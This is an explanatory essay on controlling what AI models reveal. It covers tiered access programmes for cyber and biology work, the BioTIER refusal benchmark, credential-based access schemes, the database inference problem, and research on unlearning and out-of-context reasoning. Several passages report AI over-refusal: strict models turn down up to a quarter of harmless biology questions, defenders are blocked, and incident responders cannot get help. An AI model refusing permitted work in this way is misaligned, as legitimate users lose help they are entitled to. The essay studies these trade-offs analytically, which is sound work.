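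In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, presumably because the card discusses biological and cyber risks at length. Opus 4.8 answered instead, and he thought it did a fine job. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users decide whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### The tiers at the end of 2026

| Access | Who can get it | What they receive |
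|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | The public | The full model, with classifiers and a fallback |
| Claude Mythos | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | The same underlying model, with fewer safeguards in some areas |
| OpenAI standard access | Ordinary customers | General models with every check in place |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved security defenders | General models with looser cyber safeguards |
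| Daybreak Red | Approved specialists in exploits and attack testing | Models trained specially for cybersecurity |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted life-science organisations | General models that answer more dual-use biology questions |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. The company divided it into Blue and Red in August 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. Applicants prove their identity and agree to approved uses, and since September individual members have also needed a hardware security key.

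Astra's launch in September was more cautious. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and its full cyber safeguards, and planned to widen access in phases. It also measured how many defensive requests the models completed with and without Blue access:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
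| Attack exercises against one's own systems | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every request to find, analyse or patch a flaw. The standard tier is close to useless for a defender whose job includes proving that a flaw is real, but the right permission restores most of what that tier withholds. The infusion-pump question falls between patching and proving, so whether the engineer gets an answer could easily depend on her tier.

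Looser filters aren't enough for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filters around the model. The refusals therefore came from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

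The top tier runs on different weights from the others, and it isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Someone with access to both models has to choose the right one for each question. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber all concern security, so they don't show whether its special training made it worse at other subjects, such as the pharmacology that the engineer needs.

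The main change since October is a successor to that model, which OpenAI introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) and trained to find and validate flaws while staying within the scope the researcher sets. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI first released it to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account checks. OpenAI claims it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. According to the same article, some security researchers complain that Blue's remaining limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted models.

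### How often the checks stop harmless requests

Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and the average includes users who never ask about a restricted subject. If one session in ten concerned biology or security and all the triggers occurred in those sessions, up to half of them could be affected.

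Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and expected to reduce mistakes after launch. It reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber skills, and the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

Wrongful refusals can matter most in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio on the July attack against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. He says a gap in access left Hugging Face's responders unable to use frontier models during the attack, and he thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap.

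OpenAI publishes more exact figures for biology. On harmless biology questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.917 for avoiding needless refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.989 and Astra 0.978. Astra was slightly more likely than Sol to refuse a harmless question, but it scored higher for safety on dual-use questions, at 0.970 compared with Sol's 0.911. These scores cover only the models' own behaviour, and the filters around them can block more.

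SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards, including those filters. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so wrongful refusals rose from about 1% to nearly 5%. But Astra also refused more of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, 82.9% compared with 66.2% for Sol.

### BioTIER

SecureBio's test is a benchmark that Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe in *BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three sets:

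- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions)** covers the narrow range of knowledge that could help someone cause a pandemic or similar disaster. Marshall and colleagues want developers to leave it out of training data and models to refuse it, with an exception for vetted researchers who test the safeguards.
- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 questions)** includes general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse ordinary users but answer verified scientists.
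- **Related biology (144 questions)** should be open to everyone. Ten of its 24 themes lie close to the boundary, with harmless questions about risky subjects such as virology and biosafety.

The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. Unless the service reported a refusal, three smaller language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had requested. Replies with warnings or only part of the answer counted as answers, while replies that gave general information instead of the requested details counted as refusals.

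The table combines their results with SecureBio's figures for the two newer OpenAI models. Where the table shows a range, the paper's text gives that range for a group of models.

| Model | Restricted requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
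| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, so wrongful refusal is mainly a problem with the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter. Its wrongful refusals, like those of Opus 4.7, clustered in themes near the boundary, so a student of ordinary biology would meet fewer refusals than that figure suggests, and a vaccine designer would probably meet more. Anthropic's models refused conceptual as well as practical questions more often than other developers' models did.

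The column for restricted requests hides a cost to authorised users. It combines the first two sets, and the tests used ordinary access, so refusing a dual-use question counts as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 14 of the 398 restricted questions. Even if all 14 were dual-use, the model refused at least 90% of the questions that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. They didn't test accounts with special permissions, so BioTIER doesn't show whether those permissions would restore the answers.

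For unauthorised users, the refusal rate gives an upper limit on leakage. Astra gave some substantive answer to 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, but BioTIER doesn't measure whether those answers were correct or useful.

Service-level checks can also change within weeks, so an organisation that relies on a tier can't assume that an earlier test still holds. In July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models that they had tested only weeks earlier. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on restricted questions had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. All four models answered harmless questions about as often as before, so Gemini's stricter policy had very little effect on its ordinary users.

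Neither BioTIER nor OpenAI's published evaluations give a score for questions that span a permitted and a restricted domain. BioTIER assigns each question to a single set. OpenAI tests biology and cybersecurity separately, and divides its biology questions into severe, dual-use and benign. Harmless questions near the boundary are useful for testing over-caution, but each still falls on one side of it.

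BioTIER's yes-or-no scoring wouldn't handle joint questions well either. If an ordinary user asks the infusion-pump question, the ideal response may be to list the drugs but withhold the details of the flaw, and a yes-or-no score can't record a partial answer.

### Matching credentials to categories

All these checks have to judge a request mainly by its words. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that many questions can't be judged by their words alone. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Like the earlier question about mutations and vaccines, it could come from a vaccine designer or an attacker, and anyone can give a false reason for asking.

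He proposes that services rely on verified facts about the user:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. The provider chooses a form of verification for each category.
3. A classifier checks which category the model's output belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the credential for it, the service refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. When the classifier is unsure, the service can instead allow the answer with extra logging and review.

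In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR (a gene-editing method) require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. The classifier could be a filter like those already in use, or each category could have its own removable module that triggers the check when it activates. Wybitul did not test any of these versions.

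On wrongful refusals, he argues that nobody is worse off if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as she does now, or get verified and receive the answer. This holds only if the provider doesn't start refusing more questions once verification is available. Doing so is a real temptation, because the provider can defend a stricter filter by pointing to the approved tier.

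Wrongful answers are harder to prevent, because doing so means restricting some questions that anyone can ask today. Wybitul argues that this is worthwhile for pathogen biology. Refusing ambiguous questions by default would make it harder to assemble restricted content from permitted answers. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites one existing set of classifiers that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

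Like Anthropic's 5% of sessions, the 0.85% is an average over all users, and a virologist's share could be most of the working day. The figure is described as an upper bound, but it doesn't include questions on other subjects that a classifier mistakes for questions about pathogens.

Verification is also a limited test of purpose. Marshall and colleagues, who recommend a similar scheme, warn that people share credentials and that proving someone's identity doesn't prove their intent. Requiring certificates can also exclude legitimate users. A vaccine designer who works only at a computer may have no reason to hold a biosafety certificate, and some countries may not issue an equivalent. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases. He also acknowledges that tying a real name to every sensitive question creates a privacy risk.

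The categories also have to be well defined. Wybitul wants experts to break broad subjects into small components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying a pathogen, and rate each one separately. He concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of components that harmless work also needs. BioTIER shows how restrictions can miss an entire topic. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest Claude models answered when they should have refused.

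Wybitul doesn't discuss an answer that belongs to two categories. The obvious rule is to release it only if the user holds the credentials for every category it touches. That works when the classifier is right, but each category the user lacks is another chance for a mistake. If the classifier wrongly detects each of them with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the user lacks *m* categories, the chance of a wrongful refusal is:

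1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

With an error rate of 1% per category, a user who lacks three categories would have about 3% of her permitted answers blocked, and one who lacks ten would have nearly 10% blocked. Small categories let a provider restrict less at a time, but they give the classifier more chances to be wrong. Answers to joint questions are probably wrongly blocked most often, because they use the vocabulary of several subjects.

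OpenAI's access programmes resemble Wybitul's scheme with two large categories, biology and cybersecurity, each with its own eligibility rules. Individuals can apply for cybersecurity access, while the biology programme is for organisations. An independent researcher who wants to secure the software in a virology laboratory might therefore get access for only the cybersecurity part of her question. The system card's description of the two programmes doesn't explain how they combine, even for an organisation admitted to both.

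## Working out restricted facts from permitted ones

Commercial services check each answer separately, but a user can collect many permitted answers that together sometimes reveal a restricted fact. Database researchers call this the inference problem, and the textbook *Security in Computing* traces it to at least 1970. Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues also count inferences that draw on the user's prior knowledge, which no database can control, as part of the problem.

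### A salary worked out from a staff directory

Suppose the hospital restricts its payroll but lets every ward manager see the pay scale, the staff directory and people's start dates. A grade 6 nurse earns £38,000 plus £1,200 for each completed year of service, up to five years. The directory lists Ms Okafor as grade 6, and she started four years ago:

38,000 + 4 × 1,200 = £42,800

The manager now has her exact salary without opening the payroll.

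This works because grade and years of service together determine the salary, a relationship that database researchers call a functional dependency. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that such a dependency can hold for only some staff. Two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but a lower-ranked employee's job title may be enough to determine their salary. So the same restriction can protect the salaries of the hospital's directors but not those of its nurses.

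The UC Davis project identifies five types of inference and looks for them by auditing users' queries and the tables they return. It doesn't try to find every inference, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

Aggregation is a related problem in which a collection is sensitive although no single entry is, and nobody has to deduce a new fact. The hospital may give any caller one doctor's extension but keep the complete phone list private, since the list would help someone impersonate staff. Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, in *NCSC Technical Report*, address both problems in guidance for people who build secure databases, but the remedies differ. A cap on the number of entries per user deals with aggregation fairly well, but it doesn't protect Ms Okafor's salary, which a user can work out from only three lookups.

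### Why tracking the source of data isn't enough

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes how to track permissions when a program combines data. In the model, processes move information between storage objects, such as files, and the information has security classes. When a process computes a result from data in two classes, the result gets the join of those classes and may go only to people cleared for that join. The clerk may therefore receive an answer computed from pharmacology and billing data, because he is cleared for the class {pharmacology, billing}, but not an answer that also uses patient records.

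The difficulty is that the clerk can learn the same fact in two ways. If a program reads a diagnosis from the patient's file, the diagnosis belongs to patient records, but if the clerk works it out from an invoice for lithium, it belongs to {pharmacology, billing}, and he is allowed to have it. The class depends on where the information came from, even though the fact is worded the same way in both cases.

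The classical remedy is to restrict more facts. Hiding the pay scale, the grades or the start dates would stop users from calculating a nurse's exact salary. But job applicants need the pay scale, and managers may need grades to decide who can supervise a ward and start dates to calculate leave. To protect 400 nurses' salaries this way, the hospital might have to hide 400 start dates from managers who had permission to see them. Even then, a manager who can see that a nurse is grade 6 knows that she earns between £38,000 and £44,000.

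Brodsky, Farkas and Jajodia (2000), in *Secure databases*, propose a more selective remedy called a Disclosure Monitor. It adds an inference engine to ordinary access control to work out what sensitive information a user could get by combining non-sensitive data with the database's own rules. A manager might then be able to see Ms Okafor's grade or her start date, but not both. This works for managers who need only one of them, but a manager with a good reason to see both is still blocked. The engine can also use only the rules that somebody has written down.

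Refusals can also reveal information. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a user who learns something about Ann because the database rejects an update to her record. The database could instead keep different versions of a record for different levels of clearance, which is called polyinstantiation, or use a cover story, a false value that hides the existence of the real one. A false diagnosis in a hospital's records could injure someone, so the hospital would probably have to accept some leakage through refusals. Similarly, if a model refused to discuss medication only for psychiatric patients, a refusal would reveal that the patient was one of them.

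### Removing one family relation from a model

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) extends the inference problem to facts stored in a model's weights. In its example, a model unlearns the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still answers correctly that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, so anyone who asks about both relationships can deduce the removed fact.

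Removing a fact from a model is *superficial* if the fact still follows from what remains, and *deep* if it doesn't. Let K be the set of facts the model has, U the set that unlearning removes, and R a list of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by those rules. A method deeply unlearns the fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

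Adding an invented sister called Nora shows what this requires. Suppose the model has six facts about the family:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt. (This is the target.)
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Camila's husband is Xavier.
5. Camila's child is Nora.
6. Wyatt's sister is Nora.

The target follows from fact 2 alone, from facts 3 and 4 together, and from facts 5 and 6 together. Removing the target therefore means deleting facts 1 and 2, one of facts 3 and 4, and one of facts 5 and 6. That gives four sets of four facts, and each is minimal because putting any one fact back would restore the target.

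Fact 2 restates the target, so losing it is unavoidable. But each of the four sets also deletes two of the other four facts, which nobody asked to restrict. If the developer deletes the facts about the marriage and the sister, the model can no longer answer a permitted question about Camila's husband. Real sets are larger, since a family also has uncles, nieces and grandparents. Wu and colleagues say that deeply unlearning a single fact from their dataset can mean removing more than ten.

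That dataset describes 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs. Its 48 rules connect the relationships. Two of the printed rules imply that a child's spouse is also a child. This looks like a misprint, but if the code used the same rules, some removal sets would be larger than necessary. The researchers fine-tuned four models until they had memorised the dataset, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one fact at a time.

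Each method's *recall* is the share of a minimal set that it removed, measured on the minimal set it came closest to removing. Its *accuracy* is the share of all other facts that survived. No method reached 0.8 on both. The best average accuracy at a recall of 0.8 or more was 0.77, from gradient ascent (training that raises the model's error on the target) on Llama2-7b. The dataset has about 700 facts, so removing one at that accuracy means losing around 160 others. When gradient ascent removed only the target itself, regardless of what could be inferred from the remaining facts, it lost almost no accuracy.

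Even this understates the loss, because a recall of 0.8 may not be enough to protect the target. A method that deletes facts 1, 2 and 4 has a recall of 0.75, but a user can still derive the target through Nora. Only a recall of 1 guarantees that every derivation is broken.

Accuracy fell most on the facts closest to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, it stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships. When a developer filters out a whole domain, neighbouring subjects are affected most, and the same seems to happen within a single family.

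### Larger models and real facts

Real knowledge rarely comes with a complete list of rules, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a judge instead. They applied an unlearning method to 200 facts that a model had learned about real people and places, then asked the model about connected facts up to three steps away. A stronger language model, acting as the judge, rated from 0 to 5 how well it could infer each target fact from those answers alone. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of PhD students.

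One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer gave this fact with confidence. But it still linked B+H Architects with Brookfield Office Properties and still named that company as the building's owner, so the judge could infer the architect. This inference is plausible but not certain, since an owner may hire several firms, so a system that checks only strict logic would miss it.

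In most of the settings tested, counting connected facts lowered the unlearning score by at least 20%, and in more than half by over 30%. Some of the larger percentage drops come from methods that had barely worked to begin with. A more informative example is the drop from 0.70 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B with NegGrad+, a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts to keep. Another method scored 0.94 on the same model even with connected facts counted, but it also changed the model's answers on about 39% of nearby facts that had no bearing on the targets.

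Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce this damage by choosing which supporting facts to remove. Their method treats the facts as a network and finds the paths of reasoning that lead to the target. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then removes the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path, known as a minimum cut.

In the family example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for Wyatt's father, 0.6 for the marriage, 0.8 for Nora as Camila's child and 0.7 for Nora as Wyatt's sister. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes the marriage and the sister, for a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Removing the other two would total 1.7. Confidence is convenient to use but has little to do with who needs a fact, so the hospital would do better to weight each fact by the number of authorised users who rely on it.

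They tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B with facts about the characters in Harry Potter. The first number in each cell shows how thoroughly unlearning broke the known paths to the targets, where 1 means completely. The second is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. NPO is an unlearning method that penalises the answers to be forgotten, and the version in the table also trains on facts to keep.

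| Model and method | Remove the targets only | Remove all supporting facts too | Remove the minimum cut too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

The best evidence for the minimum cut comes from Qwen with NPO, where the cut broke most of the paths and lost far fewer neighbouring facts than removing everything did. With gradient ascent on the same model, it saved few extra neighbouring facts. Gemma's perfect score in the third row is misleading because the model's score on reasoning tasks also fell to zero, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to this kind of question.

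The first number is also an average over paths, so it can overstate how well a target is hidden. If a target has 20 paths and unlearning breaks 19, the score is about 0.95, but a user can still infer the target through the remaining path. On Qwen, the average score for the minimum cut fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the search found a smaller share of the paths to the later targets.

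Finding the paths is hard even with full access to the model. The researchers first asked the model about each person and followed up the names in its answers. When they also read names from its internal state that weren't in its answers, they found 66% more valid paths on Gemma and 18% more on Qwen. A hospital that made its own list of dangerous combinations would presumably miss many too.

### Facts that no training text states

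In the family example, the user asks for two facts and draws the conclusion. A model can also draw conclusions itself during training, from evidence spread over thousands of texts, and later state them in answer to a single question. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The reasoning is inductive because no single text implies the conclusion, and out of context because the evidence isn't in the prompt.

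Their best-known experiment hides a city behind a label:

1. The researchers gave five cities meaningless names, so that Paris became "City 50337".
2. They wrote about 5,000 training examples for each one, giving its distance or direction from known cities. One example puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.
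3. They left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one, because "City 50337 is 15 km from Versailles" would nearly give the answer away.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples, ten times with different labels.
5. They asked each model what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no room for written reasoning.

The distance from Sydney places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the possibilities to two points, and a third shows which is correct. To name the city, the model also needs to know where cities are, which it could only have learned in its earlier training.

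The models named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. They also chose the right local food 57% of the time in a multiple-choice test where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. But they were noticeably worse at predicting distances from the hidden city to nearby cities than to distant ones, so they could use what they had inferred better for some purposes than for others.

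In another task, the training texts contained only the outcomes of coin flips, and the models had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers weren't very accurate, but the researchers could use the probabilities a model assigned to tell which of these two coins it had trained on, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

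Models did worse when the hidden structure was more complicated. Models trained on inputs and outputs could usually write a simple function such as x + 14, but they struggled with functions that both multiply and add. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one hidden function to the result of another. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair more often than chance but not reliably. Treutlein and colleagues think models of that time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. The training data was also unusual in containing thousands of examples about each hidden fact and little else.

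A billing adapter's training data might be fairly similar to that. Suppose it trains on years of invoices that show the same patient number next to lithium, regular blood tests and visits to one clinic. No invoice states a diagnosis, but the adapter might still learn to give one. The clerk could then get the diagnosis with a single question. A Disclosure Monitor that follows each user's queries would not detect a suspicious combination, because the adapter combined the facts during training.

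### What newer models do

Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, though they couldn't control for differences in how OpenAI trained the two models. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, extends the idea to deductions a model makes while answering. One of his examples is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps has to find the year and then the winner internally. For more on this ability, Evans first recommends recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt, which he considers a notable update on earlier research.

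Models can also infer facts about their own training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to make consistently risky choices could, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on simple relations such as a < b and b < c, then asked about a and c without repeating those relations. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

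Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five prominent language models, which complicates measuring leakage. A model that has learned to associate two things will extend the association to new cases, whether or not one causes the other. If most lithium patients in the training data also attend a certain clinic, the model might attribute bipolar disorder to everyone who attends it.

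A leakage score based on accuracy would count only the correct diagnoses. The wrong ones disclose nothing, but the clerk can't tell which are wrong, and a false rumour about a patient's mental health could do as much harm as a true one.

None of these studies repeats the hidden-city test on a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and Yu and colleagues measured gains from written reasoning, so current models would probably do better still, particularly when they can think before answering.

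### What isolated weights guarantee

SecureLLM's guarantee and the stricter non-interference condition both concern the route by which information reaches an answer, just like Denning's classes.

Information theory gives an exact limit. Let R be the restricted data, P everything that the permitted weights learned from (including the public texts behind the base model), and O the answers that the clerk receives. If the system computes O from P without using R, then:

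I(R; O) ≤ I(R; P)

Here I(R; P) measures how much seeing P would reduce someone's uncertainty about R. So the answers can reveal no more about the restricted data than the permitted data already does. If the two are unrelated, I(R; P) is zero and the answers reveal nothing about the restricted data. But the guarantee doesn't protect a restricted fact that the permitted data determines, such as Ms Okafor's salary.

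Most cases lie in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the hospital's patients have bipolar disorder, and that doctors prescribe lithium to 40% of them but to only 0.05% of other patients. For a patient with lithium on an invoice, Bayes' rule gives the probability of bipolar disorder as:

(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.89

The clerk's probability estimate has risen from 1% to 89%, even though the isolation worked perfectly and an audit of the adapters would find nothing wrong.

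Isolation is still worth having because an adapter that isn't loaded can't leak information the way a secret in the prompt can. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. None of the stories contained the word, but a second model identified it from the story's themes and setting in up to 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers gave firmer instructions to hide the word, some models avoided its subject so carefully that the avoidance revealed it. A hospital that pasted a patient's record into the clerk's prompt with an instruction to keep it confidential could expect similar leaks.

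The guarantee also doesn't cover information that users bring to the system. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, for example, could answer biology questions once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover two users who pool their answers either, even if they draw a conclusion that neither could have reached alone. People can combine individually permitted answers towards a restricted end in sensitive sciences as well as in payroll.

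### Restricted facts that nobody can derive

All these examples involve restricted facts that are closely related to permitted ones. Many facts aren't:

| Restricted fact | Permitted information that bears on it | What a user can work out |
|---|---|---|
| A grade 6 nurse's salary | Pay scale, grade, start date | The exact figure |
| A patient's diagnosis | Drugs on the invoices, pharmacology | A probable answer, for some drugs |
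| A director's negotiated salary | Salaries at similar hospitals | A rough range |
| The hospital's protocol for a trial drug | Published protocols for similar drugs | The general outline |
| A patient's randomly assigned record number | None | Nothing |

A random ten-digit number is the clearest example of a restricted fact that cannot be worked out from permitted ones. Someone who has read every other document in the hospital still has one chance in ten billion of guessing it. The random biographies that El Feghali and colleagues used contain facts of the same kind.

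Some biographical facts in the dataset of Wu and colleagues can be guessed even though they can't be deduced. None of the 48 rules produces a birth year, birthplace or job, but the researchers made the family realistic, so a child's birth year depends on the mother's, and most children were born in the same state as a parent. Anyone who has the parents' details can therefore guess a child's birthplace much better than chance. A test based only on logical rules would count that birthplace as safe.

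Procedures are harder to infer than single facts because many details have to be right together. Suppose the trial-drug protocol involves 12 separate choices of dose, timing and monitoring, and that a good pharmacologist would guess each one correctly 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.8¹², or about 7%. That low chance protects the protocol only if every detail matters. A version with ten correct choices might be close enough for some purposes, and the user could test it and correct the mistakes. Unpublished results are also hard to infer exactly. A user might work out from pharmacology that a new drug will lower blood pressure, but not by how much in the hospital's own patients.

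Experiments on models give mixed evidence about how much can be derived. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without certain Wikipedia articles, it could infer only some of the facts unique to those articles. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes models trained with and without the texts that supported a set of facts. Removing those texts lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the facts by only 3.7 points with one collection of texts and 3.2 with another.

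The two results may be compatible. Ghosal and colleagues looked at facts from a single source, while *Under the Influence* counted a fact as supported only if the two names in it occurred together at least ten times. Facts that come up so often probably leave traces elsewhere. The second test was also noisy. On the 601 supported facts in the first collection, the filtered model scored 3.7 points lower than the full model, a net loss of about 22 facts. It missed 52 that the full model had right, so it must have had about 30 right that the full model missed. Better inference is unlikely to explain these. *Under the Influence* attributes such gains to interference between different relations in the multiple-choice test.

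This suggests that isolated weights can protect only some of the information in the hospital's patient records, such as record numbers, appointment notes and most details that appear in a single letter. The clerk could still infer a diagnosis when the drug names on the invoices make it obvious, unless the hospital also hid those names, which the clerk needs in order to check the bills.
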